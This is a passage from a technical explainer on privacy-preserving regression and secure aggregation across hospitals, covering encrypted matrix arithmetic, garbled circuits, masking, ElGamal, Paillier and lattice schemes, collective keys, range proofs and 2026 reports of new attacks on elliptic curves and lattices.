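Multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages. If *p* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ and *q* = *q*₁ + *q*₂, then *pq* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₁*q*₂ + *p*₂*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂. The first party encrypts *p*₁, *q*₁ and *p*₁*q*₁ under its own key and sends them to the second. The second party knows *p*₂ and *q*₂, and it can multiply an encrypted number by a known one through repeated addition. It computes an encryption of *pq*, subtracts a random number and sends the result back. The first party decrypts this result and keeps it as its share of *pq*, while the second party keeps the random number as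 its share. A second exchange removes the extra scaling factor, which was 2⁶⁴ in the experiment.

To solve the system, the parties must invert *A* without dividing. They use Newton's method, which finds 1/*a* by repeatedly replacing a guess *z* with *z*(2 − *az*). For *a* = 4 and a first guess of 0.1, the next guesses are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. A similar procedure inverts matrices using only multiplication and subtraction. Stopping as soon as the answer settles would reveal something about *A*, so the parties can fix the number of repetitions beforehand.

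Hall and colleagues tested the protocol on 51,016 households from a US population survey, predicting the logarithm of income from 22 features. The weights agreed with those from ordinary software to at least three decimal places. The calculation took two days, one to compute *A* across three simulated parties that held different columns and one to invert it. Hospitals with complete records would compute their parts of *A* locally and need only the second day.

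Every party learns θ but none learns *A* or *b*, so *R*² and the standard errors each require more encrypted arithmetic. The parties may choose to reveal less than these statistics, for example only that a *p*-value is below 0.001.

### A garbled circuit

In 2013 Nikolaenko and colleagues kept homomorphic encryption for the additions but solved the system with a different tool. Their design uses two servers that must not collude. The Evaluator adds the ciphertexts and receives the model, while the Crypto Service Provider holds the decryption key. Data contributors send their encrypted sums once and can then go offline.

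The servers solve the system with a garbled circuit, a method that lets two participants compute a function bit by bit without seeing the bits. The key holder writes the solver as a network of simple gates, such as AND and OR, connected by wires. For each wire it draws two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate it makes a table with one row per combination of input bits. Each row contains the key for the correct output bit, encrypted with the two matching input keys. The key holder shuffles the rows within each table and sends the tables to the Evaluator.

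The Evaluator has exactly one key for each input wire, so it can unlock only one row of each table. That row contains a key for the output wire, but the Evaluator cannot tell whether the key stands for 0 or 1. It works through millions of gates this way. The key holder discloses the meaning of the keys only for the last wires, which carry θ.

To get the encrypted totals into the circuit, the Evaluator adds a random mask to each one, so that a total of 108 might become 5,399. The key holder decrypts 5,399, from which it can learn nothing about the 108, and sends the wire keys for that number. The Evaluator gets the wire keys for its mask, 5,291, by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver takes one of two items without the sender learning which. The circuit subtracts the mask and then solves the system.

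The solver uses Cholesky decomposition, which factors *A* + λ*I* into a triangular matrix and its transpose. Solving two triangular systems by substitution then gives the weights. Cholesky decomposition suits a garbled circuit because its steps are the same for any data. Gaussian elimination may have to swap rows depending on the values, so its circuit would have to contain every possible path.

Adding the encrypted sums of 10 million people with 20 features took 52 minutes, and 100 million took 8.75 hours. Doing the additions inside the circuit too would have taken more than three days for 10 million people. The additions took so long because each person encrypted a separate record. If three hospitals held the same 100 million records, the Evaluator would add only three sets of ciphertexts. The circuit doesn't depend on the number of records. For 20 features it took up about 270 megabytes,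 and it ran in one and a half to just over five minutes on the real datasets with that many features.

Nikolaenko and colleagues estimate that their system would take roughly 3 minutes on a problem the size of Hall and colleagues' survey, which took Hall's system two days. This comparison overstates the progress because they extrapolated the 3 minutes from smaller tests, and half of the two days went into combining columns, which Nikolaenko's system does not do.

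The design also includes checks against a cheating server, although the tested software omitted them. The Evaluator knows θ, so it can compute an encryption of (*A* + λ*I*)θ − *b*, which is almost zero if θ is correct. This check catches a key holder that supplied a circuit for the wrong function. A dishonest Evaluator could run the regression on a single person's ciphertexts to learn about that person. To prevent this, the key holder decrypts the sum only after receiving a proof that it includes everyone on an approved list.

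### A random mask

*Privacy-preserving ridge regression with only linearly-homomorphic encryption* (Giacomelli, Jha and colleagues, 2018) replaces the garbled circuit with a random matrix. One server again holds the encrypted totals and the other holds the key. Here *A* includes the λ*I* term. The first server picks a random invertible matrix *R* and a random vector *r*. Since it knows both, it can compute encryptions of *AR* and *b* + *Ar* by adding and scaling ciphertexts. The key holder decrypts these, solves (*AR*)*w* = *b* + *Ar* and returns *w*. The first server then computes *Rw* − *r*, which equals *A*⁻¹(*b* + *Ar*) − *r* = *A*⁻¹*b* = θ.

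In the two-hospital example, suppose *R* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and *r* = (1, 2). The key holder then sees

25*w*₁ + 20*w*₂ = 65
85*w*₁ + 70*w*₂ = 233

and returns *w* = (−2.2, 6). The first server computes *Rw* = (1.6, 3.8), subtracts *r* and gets (0.6, 1.8), the same intercept and slope as before.

With ordinary numbers, the masked matrix would still reveal something about the size of *A*. The real protocol therefore does all its arithmetic modulo *N*, where a random *R* hides *A* completely. But θ then comes out as a whole number modulo *N*, and the server must find the fraction it represents. Modulo 101, for instance, 41 represents an intercept of 0.6, or 3/5, because 5 × 41 = 205 leaves a remainder of 3. The fraction is unique only if *N* is large compared with the possible numerators and denominators, which grow quickly with the number of features. For 20 features with three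 decimals and 10 million records, the published bound requires an *N* of about 1,770 bits, although the totals alone would fit in fewer than 50 bits.

On a forest-fire dataset that both teams used, the masking protocol solved the system in about 3 seconds and sent less than 83 kilobytes. The garbled circuit had taken 46 seconds and sent 83 megabytes. Giacomelli and colleagues report under 2 minutes for 10 million records, compared with more than 50 minutes for the older system, but they divided the records among ten parties instead of encrypting each record separately.

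The main example is the dosing model for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A consortium of 21 research groups (22 according to the review *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*) had pooled data on more than 5,700 patients and fitted a linear regression. The masking protocol can compute the same model in under 3 minutes without any group revealing its data. According to the review, variants of two genes, together with non-genetic factors of the kind hospitals already record, explain roughly half of the variation in the required dose.

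### What hiding the totals costs

The four methods differ mainly in who sees what.

| Method | Who learns *A* and *b* | Who learns θ | What keeps the rest hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt the totals (Ghosh and colleagues) | Everyone who receives the totals | The same people | The secure sum or collective key |
| Encrypted matrix arithmetic (Hall and colleagues) | Nobody | All parties | At least one party does not collude |
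| Garbled circuit (Nikolaenko and colleagues) | Nobody | The Evaluator | The two servers do not collude |
| Random mask (Giacomelli and colleagues) | Nobody | The server that adds the ciphertexts | The two servers do not collude |

A party that knows θ still learns something about the others' data. Hospital A can substitute the weights and its own sums into the system to get one equation per weight that B's sums must satisfy. In the example, A gets two equations for B's five unknown sums, whereas the decrypted totals would give A all five. With 20 features and an intercept, A would get 21 equations for 252 unknowns.

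Small changes to a protocol can undo this protection. A later variant of the masking method avoids the search for fractions by returning a numerator for each weight and a common denominator, the determinant of *A*. In the example, the numerators would be 30 and 90, and the denominator 50. *Privacy Preserving Feature Selection for Sparse Linear Regression* (Akavia, Galili and colleagues, 2024) shows that revealing the determinant violates privacy, because it discloses information about the data that θ alone does not.

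Their own protocol selects features while keeping *A* hidden. It repeatedly fits a model and drops the features with the smallest weights, without revealing the intermediate models or the order in which it drops features. Reducing 40 gene measurements to 8 took just under a day, compared with seconds on unencrypted data. Increasing the number of records 512-fold, to 802,816, added only 10% to the running time. An analyst with the decrypted totals could try many selections in a minute, so hiding *A* makes most sense when the parties have already settled on the features.

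### One-shot federated ridge regression

Federated learning researchers have recently returned to the closed-form solution. In Alsulaimawi's January 2026 paper, mentioned in the first section, each party sends its matrix and vector to a server, which adds them and solves for the weights. The weights exactly match those from training on the pooled data, because the parties' matrices and vectors add up to the pooled ones, and the pooled matrix plus λ*I* is invertible for every λ above zero. Ghosh and colleagues did the same arithmetic twenty years earlier, but they protected the individual matrices. The server in the 2026 protocol receives them unencrypted, though encrypting them would not change the result.

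The experiments compare this single-round method with federated averaging on artificial data, using 20 parties with 500 records each and 100 features. The single-round method had a mean squared error of 0.0100, the same as training on the pooled data. Federated averaging had an error of 0.0103 after 100 rounds and 0.0102 after 500. The difference in traffic is more important. The single-round method used 0.82 megabytes, while 200 rounds of averaging used 3.2, or 3.9 times as much. The paper also reports reductions of 10 to 80 times, but those figures compare one party's upload with the total for all 20.

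If a party drops out, the server still obtains the exact ridge solution for the parties that contributed, and it can add a latecomer's sums afterwards. But if hospital B in the example fails to send its sums, the slope is 2.29 instead of 1.8, and no one can detect the difference from the remaining totals.

The saving shrinks as the number of features grows, and compared with 200 rounds of averaging, it disappears at about 800 features. A model can reach that size even if the original table has fewer columns. If the hospitals add the square of every feature and the product of every pair, 20 features become 230, and each party must encrypt 27,027 numbers instead of 252.

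One remedy is random projection, in which the parties all use the same random matrix to combine their features into a smaller number of mixtures. Going from 1,000 features to 400 mixtures cuts each party's message from 501,500 numbers to 80,600. In Alsulaimawi's test, this raised the error by 5%, and going down to 100 mixtures raised it by 42%.

Long feature vectors are common when the data are images or text. In *FedHiP* (2025), each participant passes its data through a foundation model, which is a large pretrained network, and fits only a final linear layer to the output features. With 768 features, a common length, the Gram matrix alone has 295,296 distinct entries. The participants send these matrices to the server unencrypted, which the paper justifies on the grounds that infinitely many feature tables would produce the same matrix. That argument is weaker when the features can take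 only a few values, such as 0 and 1, because most of the alternative tables are then impossible.

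## Adding encrypted numbers and decrypting only the total

For both naive Bayes and linear regression, each hospital computes a list of sums, and a server must add the lists without reading them. Three families of encryption allow this, and they differ in how large a total they can handle, how many numbers fit into one ciphertext and how easily a party can prove something about a hidden number. They also rest on different mathematical problems, and researchers using AI models found new attacks on some of these problems in the autumn of 2026.

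### Elliptic-curve ElGamal

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everyone agrees on a starting point *B* (unrelated to hospital B), and *mB* means the sum of *m* copies of *B*. A computer can calculate *mB* quickly even if *m* has dozens of digits. Finding *m* from *mB* is called the discrete logarithm problem, and it is infeasible to solve if *m* is large and random.

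The key holder picks a secret number *k* and publishes *K* = *kB*. To encrypt *m*, a party picks a fresh random number *r* and sends two points:

(*rB*, *mB* + *rK*)

The mask *rK* hides the message. The key holder multiplies the first point by *k*, which gives *k*(*rB*) = *rK*, and subtracts this from the second point to get *mB*. Adding two ciphertexts point by point adds both their messages and their masks, so the result is an encryption of the sum of the messages.

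Here is the count of flu patients with fever again, with a secret key of 17 and small random numbers.

| Hospital | *m* | *r* | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 2 | (2*B*, 58*B*) |
| B | 15 | 4 | (4*B*, 83*B*) |
| C | 41 | 6 | (6*B*, 143*B*) |
| Sum | 80 | 12 | (12*B*, 284*B*) |

The key holder computes 17 × 12*B* = 204*B* and subtracts it from 284*B*, which leaves 80*B*. In a real system each point is a pair of long coordinates, and nobody can tell from the coordinates that a given point is 58*B*.

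The key holder now has the point 80*B* and still needs the number 80. Drynx, a system by Froelicher and colleagues that uses this scheme, looks the point up in a table of multiples of *B*. For this count, 300 entries are enough. The table can be much smaller than the range of possible totals if the key holder also uses subtraction. For totals up to a million, the key holder stores the first 1,000 multiples and repeatedly subtracts 1,000*B* from the decrypted point until the result is in the table. In general, a total below *M* takes about √*M* stored points and at most √*M* subtractions.

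The search limits how large the totals can be. In the earlier example with a million records and 20 fractional bits, the entries of the Gram matrix needed 61 bits, which would require a table of about 1.5 billion points. If the hospitals round each sum only once, the totals need 41 bits, and 1.5 million points are enough. Nobody can read a total outside the searched range, so one party could ruin the result by encrypting a huge random number. Range proofs prevent this too.

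### Paillier

Pascal Paillier's scheme of 1999 needs no search. The key holder picks two large secret primes and publishes their product *N*. To encrypt *m*, a party picks a random *r* and computes

*c* = (1 + *N*)^*m* × *r*^*N* mod *N*²

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the messages, since they are exponents of the same number. The random factors merge into a new random factor.

With the primes 5 and 7, *N* is 35 and *N*² is 1,225. Encrypting 4 with *r* = 2 gives 88, and encrypting 9 with *r* = 3 gives 712. Their product leaves a remainder of 181 when divided by 1,225, and 181 is an encryption of 13.

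Decryption uses the fact that (1 + *N*)^*m* equals 1 + *mN* modulo *N*². The key holder knows the primes, so they can find an exponent that turns the random factor into 1. In the example this exponent is 12, the smallest number that both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1 divide. Raising 181 to the 12th power modulo 1225 gives 561, which is 1 + 16 × 35. The exponent also multiplies the message by 12, so 12*m* must leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 35. The only such *m* below 35 is 13.

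A secure *N* has about 3,072 bits, and any total below *N* can be read off directly. The hospitals could therefore pack several numbers into one ciphertext, as the election schemes do, by giving each its own block of digits. A 61-bit block holds one entry of the Gram matrix, so one ciphertext holds 50 entries. Before packing, each hospital adds an agreed offset to entries that could be negative, because a negative number would borrow from the neighbouring block.

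Packing makes range proofs more important. If a party enters 1,015 in a block meant for numbers below 1,000, the extra 1,000 carries over and raises the neighbouring count by one. The party must therefore prove separately for each block that its number is within the limit.

### Lattice schemes

Lattice schemes hide a message by adding a little noise to an equation. In a simplified version, the secret key is a number *s* and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. To encrypt *m*, a party picks a random *a* and computes *b* = *as* + 10*m* + noise. The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). With *s* = 7, the three hospitals' encrypted counts might look like this.

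| Hospital | *m* | *a* | Noise | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 123 | 1 | 102 |
| B | 15 | 456 | −2 | 340 |
| C | 41 | 789 | 2 | 935 |
| Sum | 80 | 368 | 1 | 377 |

To decrypt the sum, the key holder computes 377 − 7 × 368, which wraps around to 801. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 80. Rounding removes the accumulated noise as long as it stays below 5, so the scheme allows only a limited number of additions. Real schemes support many more than three parties.

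In a real scheme, *s* is a long list of numbers. Without the noise, an attacker could collect enough ciphertexts with known messages and solve for *s* by ordinary algebra. The noise turns this into the learning with errors problem (LWE), for which nobody has published a practical attack. Parties that don't know *s* encrypt with a public key made of noisy equations of the same kind.

The two schemes most relevant to the hospitals, BFV and CKKS, use a more compact version, Ring-LWE, in which *a*, *s* and the message are polynomials with *n* coefficients. One ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers, and adding two ciphertexts adds all their numbers at once, position by position. Both schemes can also multiply encrypted numbers, but each multiplication increases the noise and requires larger parameters. Multiplication would help the hospitals solve the regression without decrypting the totals.

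BFV (named after Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren) gives exact results for whole numbers, which suits counts. CKKS (Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song) mixes the noise with the last digits of the message, so its results are approximate, like rounded decimals. They are accurate enough for most regressions, but in 2021 Li and Micciancio showed that a ciphertext and its approximate decryption can together reveal the secret key, because the last digits disclose the noise. The usual remedy is to add more noise to the result before releasing it.

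### Which scheme suits the hospitals?

The table compares the three families at the parameters usually chosen for 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The last three rows show how much data each party would send for examples from earlier sections, assuming the counts stay below a million.

| | ElGamal, 256-bit curve | Paillier, 3,072-bit *N* | BFV or CKKS, *n* = 4,096 |
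|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one ciphertext | 64 bytes | 768 bytes | 112 kilobytes |
| Numbers per ciphertext | 1 | 50 of 61 bits each | 4,096 |
| Largest practical total | About 41 bits | Just under 3,072 bits | Depends on the modulus; 61 bits fit |
| 1,220 counts | 78 kilobytes | 6 kilobytes | 112 kilobytes |
| 252 regression sums | 16 kilobytes | 5 kilobytes | 112 kilobytes |
| 27,027 regression sums | 1.7 megabytes | 0.4 megabytes | 0.8 megabytes |

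Paillier produces the shortest messages because packing wastes little space. A lattice ciphertext is the same size whether it carries 252 numbers or 4,096. But every message in the table is smaller than a typical medical scan, so message size is a poor reason to choose between schemes when there are only a few hospitals.

Froelicher and colleagues chose ElGamal mainly because it works efficiently with zero-knowledge proofs, although they note that Drynx could use another scheme. Their proofs show that a party knows secret numbers *y*₁ and *y*₂ that satisfy *y*₁*A*₁ + *y*₂*A*₂ = *A*, where *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A* are public points. The second half of an ElGamal ciphertext, *mB* + *rK*, has this form, with *m* and *r* as the secret numbers.

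Similar proofs exist for Paillier, but they involve numbers of several thousand bits. With a lattice scheme, a party must also prove that its noise is small, because too much noise would corrupt the total. ElGamal is therefore the simplest choice for hospitals that want a proof for every number, as long as the totals are small enough to look up.

### A key that no node holds

In Drynx, the computing nodes create the collective key together. Node *i* picks a secret *k*ᵢ and publishes *K*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ*B*. The collective key is the sum of the published points:

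*K* = *K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₃ + …

Its matching secret key is the sum of all the *k*ᵢ, which no node computes. In the example, the public key 17*B* could come from three nodes with the secrets 3, 5 and 9.

Without a further check, the last node to publish could cheat. Suppose node 3 waits for the other two points and then publishes 20*B* − *K*₁ − *K*₂. The collective key becomes 20*B*, and only node 3 knows the corresponding secret, 20. To prevent this, the protocol can require each node to prove in zero knowledge that it knows the secret behind its own point. Node 3 couldn't give this proof because it doesn't know the secrets behind *K*₁ and *K*₂.

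A collective key is harder to create for Paillier, because the nodes need a number *N* that is the product of two primes none of them knows. They must either run a long joint protocol or trust an outsider to generate *N* and then delete the primes. Lattice keys add up almost as simply as ElGamal keys, but each node must add a lot of noise to its part of the decryption, which would otherwise reveal information about its secret. This noise can require larger ciphertexts than those in the table.

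### Switching the total to the querier's key

Only the querier is supposed to read the total. If the nodes decrypted a total (*C*₁, *C*₂) by each publishing *k*ᵢ*C*₁, anyone who saw the messages could subtract all these points from *C*₂, which leaves *mB*, and read the total.

Key switching solves this by turning the total into a ciphertext under the querier's own key. Drynx uses a new construction of a protocol from UnLynx, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. In the basic form of such a protocol, the querier has a secret *u* and a public key *U* = *uB*. Each node picks a random number *v*ᵢ and sends two points:

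(*v*ᵢ*B*, *v*ᵢ*U* − *k*ᵢ*C*₁)

The term −*k*ᵢ*C*₁ removes the node's share of the old mask, and *v*ᵢ*U* adds a share of a new one. The sum of the first points is the first half of the new ciphertext, and the sum of the second points plus *C*₂ is the second half. If *v* is the sum of the *v*ᵢ, the new ciphertext is (*vB*, *mB* + *vU*), an ordinary ElGamal encryption that only the querier can open.

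Suppose the querier's secret is 10, and the nodes switch the total (12*B*, 284*B*) from the example.

| Node | *k*ᵢ | *v*ᵢ | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1*B* | 10*B* − 36*B* = −26*B* |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2*B* | 20*B* − 60*B* = −40*B* |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 4*B* | 40*B* − 108*B* = −68*B* |
| Sum | 17 | 7 | 7*B* | −134*B* |

The new ciphertext is (7*B*, 150*B*), because 284 − 134 = 150. The querier subtracts 10 × 7*B* from 150*B*, gets 80*B* and looks it up. The total never appears unmasked during the process.

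A dishonest node can falsify the result. If node 3 sent −58*B* instead of −68*B*, the querier would read 90 instead of 80. Each node should therefore use the same kind of proof as above to show that it used the secret behind its published point *K*ᵢ.

The nodes could also misuse the protocol by switching hospital A's ciphertext instead of the total, since the arithmetic works equally well for both. The querier would then read 24. A node can protect A by refusing to take part until it has checked that the ciphertext is the sum of all the accepted contributions.

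### Missing nodes and colluding nodes

Decryption can proceed without a hospital but not without a computing node, because removing the mask requires every *k*ᵢ. A single node can therefore block the result deliberately. The hospitals still have their own records, so they can recover by encrypting their sums again under a key that excludes the missing node. This is inconvenient but takes little computation, since each hospital has only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers to encrypt.

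Alternatively, the nodes can use a threshold scheme in which, for example, any three of five nodes can decrypt. The computation can then continue if two nodes fail, but three colluding nodes can read every hospital's sums. With the collective key, all five would have to collude.

If all the nodes collude, they can add up their secrets and decrypt every contribution that any of them has kept. Using a new collective key for each model limits the damage, because once one honest node has deleted its secret for an old key, the others can no longer reconstruct that key, even if the honest node is later taken over. This protection holds only as long as nobody can compute the secret from the public key.

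### The problems an attacker must solve

An outsider who can compute *k* from the public key *K* can decrypt every ElGamal ciphertext under that key without any node's help, so dividing the key among more nodes provides no extra protection against this attack.

The best established methods for computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves take about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, or 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve. According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), faster methods exist for finite fields, but none are known for elliptic curves in general. Paillier, like the widely used RSA encryption and signature scheme, is secure only if factoring *N* is infeasible. Faster methods also exist for factoring, so Paillier's modulus must be much longer than an elliptic-curve key.

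A large quantum computer could solve both problems with Shor's algorithm, and the elliptic-curve problem would probably be solved first. According to Quantum Computing Report, breaking a 256-bit curve requires 1,098 logical (error-corrected) qubits, while factoring a 3,072-bit RSA modulus requires 2,043. The first figure is about half the previous estimate and comes from *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026). *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that would use a trapped-ion machine with 20,000 qubits.

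Theoretical progress has also been made on ordinary computers. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time in the worst case. Researchers in Bochum then used this work to find an algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms that is slightly faster than exponential. The Slovak news report by kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, gives its running time as 2 to the power O(*b*/(log *b*)^¼) for a *b*-bit curve. The divisor grows by only 11% between 256 and 4,096 bits, so the advantage over exponential time increases very slowly.

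In November, a team at Zhejiang University followed with a version that makes no random choices. Satoru Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA was broken?"), worked through that version for P-256, the most common standard 256-bit curve. One step alone would take far more computation than the established attack. Kanno concludes that the paper gives no reason to lower the 128-bit estimate for P-256, but does not rule out later improvements.

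### The warning of 2 December 2026

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but added in a joint statement with two other agencies that these did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA's guidance does not describe any particular algorithm as broken or weakened. However, the NSA did tell operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems, including pairing-based cryptography (which many range proofs use) and elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521.

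The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda took this list as strong evidence of a new attack. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The list excludes P-256 and names other schemes that mostly use curves of about the same size, but it leaves out RSA. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a serious threat only if quantum computers had advanced greatly.

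Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same choices would have appeared with or without a new attack. Hurst accepts that Valsorda may be right about the curves, but says that we can't tell from the public wording.

Hurst's objection weakens the argument from the list, but there is some other evidence. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) reports hearing from a reliable source that P-256 had been broken. Schneier adds that cryptographers call a scheme broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can attack it in practice.

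A joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December confirmed that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. This answers whether the lattice papers had prompted the warning, which Hurst had left open.

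The most specific claim is a rumour, reported by Cook (2026) in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, that a new algorithm reduces the security of an *N*-bit elliptic curve from *N*/2 to *N*/3 bits and leaves RSA unaffected. A 256-bit curve would then offer about 85 bits of security instead of 128. Cook estimates that one attack would cost around $100 million, plausibly between $10 million and $1 billion. If the rumour is correct, a 384-bit curve would restore 128-bit security but make each ElGamal ciphertext about 50% larger.

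It is less clear whether the discovery affects Paillier, which an advance in factoring would weaken directly. The NSA still accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which suggests that it knows of no practical way to factor numbers of that size. But Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume that it affects both RSA and elliptic curves.

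Systems that use pairings already had a smaller security margin before December. A pairing maps two curve points to an element of a large finite field, where attackers have faster methods for computing discrete logarithms. The curve bn256 was designed for 128-bit security, but Kim and Barbulescu published a better attack on such fields in 2016, and later estimates put curves of this type at about 100 bits. If the rumoured attack also applies to bn256, its security would fall to about 85 bits.

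### The new quantum algorithm for lattices

Lattice schemes are the main alternative for hospitals worried about elliptic curves, but a theoretical result has raised questions about them too. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, including versions of Ring-LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group released an assessment the same day. Some of its members had received the results two weeks earlier.

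CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as *n* to the power poly(*k*) log *n*, where *n* is the degree of the ring and *k* is the rank, roughly the number of ring components in the lattice. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

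The algorithm is no practical threat to the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG calls the amount of computation it needs "galactic" because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the smallest versions. The group expects improvements soon, but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes.

CIRG does not discuss homomorphic encryption, which may be more exposed than the standards in the long run. The standards keep *n* at 256 and increase the rank *k* for more security, whereas the speedup comes from increasing *n*. BFV and CKKS use a small rank and an *n* of 4,096 or more, so increasing *n* would apparently add less protection against a quantum computer than their designers expected.

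How much this matters in practice is unknown. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says that the advantage appears only at extremely large degrees, and that the modulus, noise size and rank strongly influence whether an attack succeeds. Homomorphic encryption uses an unusually large modulus compared with its noise, which generally makes the underlying problem easier. The formula alone cannot provide an estimate, because without its hidden factors, *n* to the power log₂ *n* is only 2⁶⁴ for *n* = 256, far below CIRG's figure.

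Before the paper appeared, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though he stressed that the attack was impractical. In a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the resources that a higher rank requires.

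CIRG also encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. In a simple hybrid for sums, each hospital could split every number into two random-looking shares and encrypt one with Paillier and the other with BFV. The querier would then add the two decrypted totals. An attacker would have to break both schemes to learn a hospital's number. The main difficulty would be the range proofs, which would have to cover a number split between two schemes.

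### Reading old ciphertexts and forging new proofs

Hurst distinguishes two dangers for internet traffic. An attacker may eventually read messages recorded today, and may forge signatures once an attack is practical. The hospitals face both dangers, on different timescales.

Stored ciphertexts are at risk for as long as the data are sensitive. Someone who copies hospital A's contribution now can wait decades for a practical attack, and changing the key later does not protect the copy. The attacker would learn A's own counts or Gram matrix, but not its table of patients.

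Permanent audit records make this worse. In Drynx, verifying nodes store the proofs permanently so an auditor can check them later. If the records also include the encrypted inputs that the proofs refer to, they preserve what a future attacker needs to recover those inputs. A commitment of the form *mB* + *rH*, where *H* is a second public point whose relation to *B* nobody knows, would be safer to keep. For any *m* there is an *r* that gives the same point, so even an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms cannot tell which number was committed.

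A party can forge a range proof only if it can break the cryptography at the time it makes the proof. In Drynx, for example, the range proof relies on digits signed by the verifier. A party that could compute the verifier's signing key could sign one million as a "digit" and prove that an absurdly large count was within bounds. Someone who knew how *H* relates to *B* could also open a commitment as any number. If the verifier creates new keys for every model, a forger must break them during one training run, which may take a few minutes.

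Hospitals whose data must stay secret for decades could therefore combine lattice encryption with range proofs on elliptic curves. The encryption would have to withstand future attacks, but the proofs would only have to be secure until the other parties had checked them. Each hospital would also have to prove that its commitment contained the same number it had encrypted. An auditor who first saw the proofs after elliptic curves had been broken would need independent evidence that the proofs were made before the attack.

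## Proving that a hidden number is within bounds

Elliptic-curve ElGamal calculates modulo the number of points on the curve, which has almost 80 digits. A party can therefore encrypt negative numbers, with −1 represented as the modulus minus 1. If hospital A enters −26 flu patients with fever instead of 24, the total falls from 80 to 30, which the querier has no reason to doubt. A huge random number would make the total unreadable, as the last section explained. Requiring hospital A to prove that its number lies between 0 and an agreed maximum prevents both kinds of input.

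### What the proof has to achieve

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three requirements that a zero-knowledge proof must meet. Completeness means that an honest party can convince an honest verifier. Soundness means that a cheating party cannot convince the verifier without knowing a secret that fits the claim. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

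The party must show that it knows a pair *m* and *r* that produces the commitment *mB* + *rH*, with *m* below 256. Proving that such a pair exists is not enough because, as the last section noted, every commitment fits every number *m* with some *r*. The party cannot know a second pair for the same commitment unless it can compute which multiple of *B* equals *H*.

The second half of an ElGamal ciphertext, *mB* + *rK*, is a commitment of this kind for anyone who does not know the collective secret key. Suppose hospital A encrypts its patient count of 200 with *r* = 2 and *K* = 17*B*, so that the second half is 234*B*. To keep the numbers small, let the curve have only 1,009 points. A can prove that it knows *m* and *r* in three steps:

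1. A picks two random numbers, say 300 and 10, and sends *D* = 300*B* + 10*K* = 470*B*.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge *c*, say 2.
3. A answers with 300 − 2 × 200 = −100 and 10 − 2 × 2 = 6.

The verifier computes 2 × 234*B* − 100*B* + 6*K*, which is 468*B* − 100*B* + 102*B* = 470*B*, and accepts because this equals *D*.

If A could also answer the challenge 3 for the same *D*, its first answer would be −300, and the difference between −100 and −300 is the secret 200. Anyone who can answer two challenges for the same *D* can therefore compute the secret, and a cheat who doesn't know it can prepare for only one of an enormous number of challenges. Someone who knows the challenge in advance can pick the answers first and calculate a matching *D* without the secret. Because anyone could make up a record of the proof this way, the record reveals nothing about the secret.

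A can avoid waiting for a verifier to send the challenge by computing it as a hash of *D* and the statement being proved. A hash function turns its input into an unpredictable number, so A must fix *D* before it learns the challenge. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir method.

### Tying the proof to the ciphertext

Hospital A could commit to 24 and prove that 24 is small, but encrypt 2,400. With ElGamal, the simplest remedy is to prove that the encrypted number itself is within bounds.

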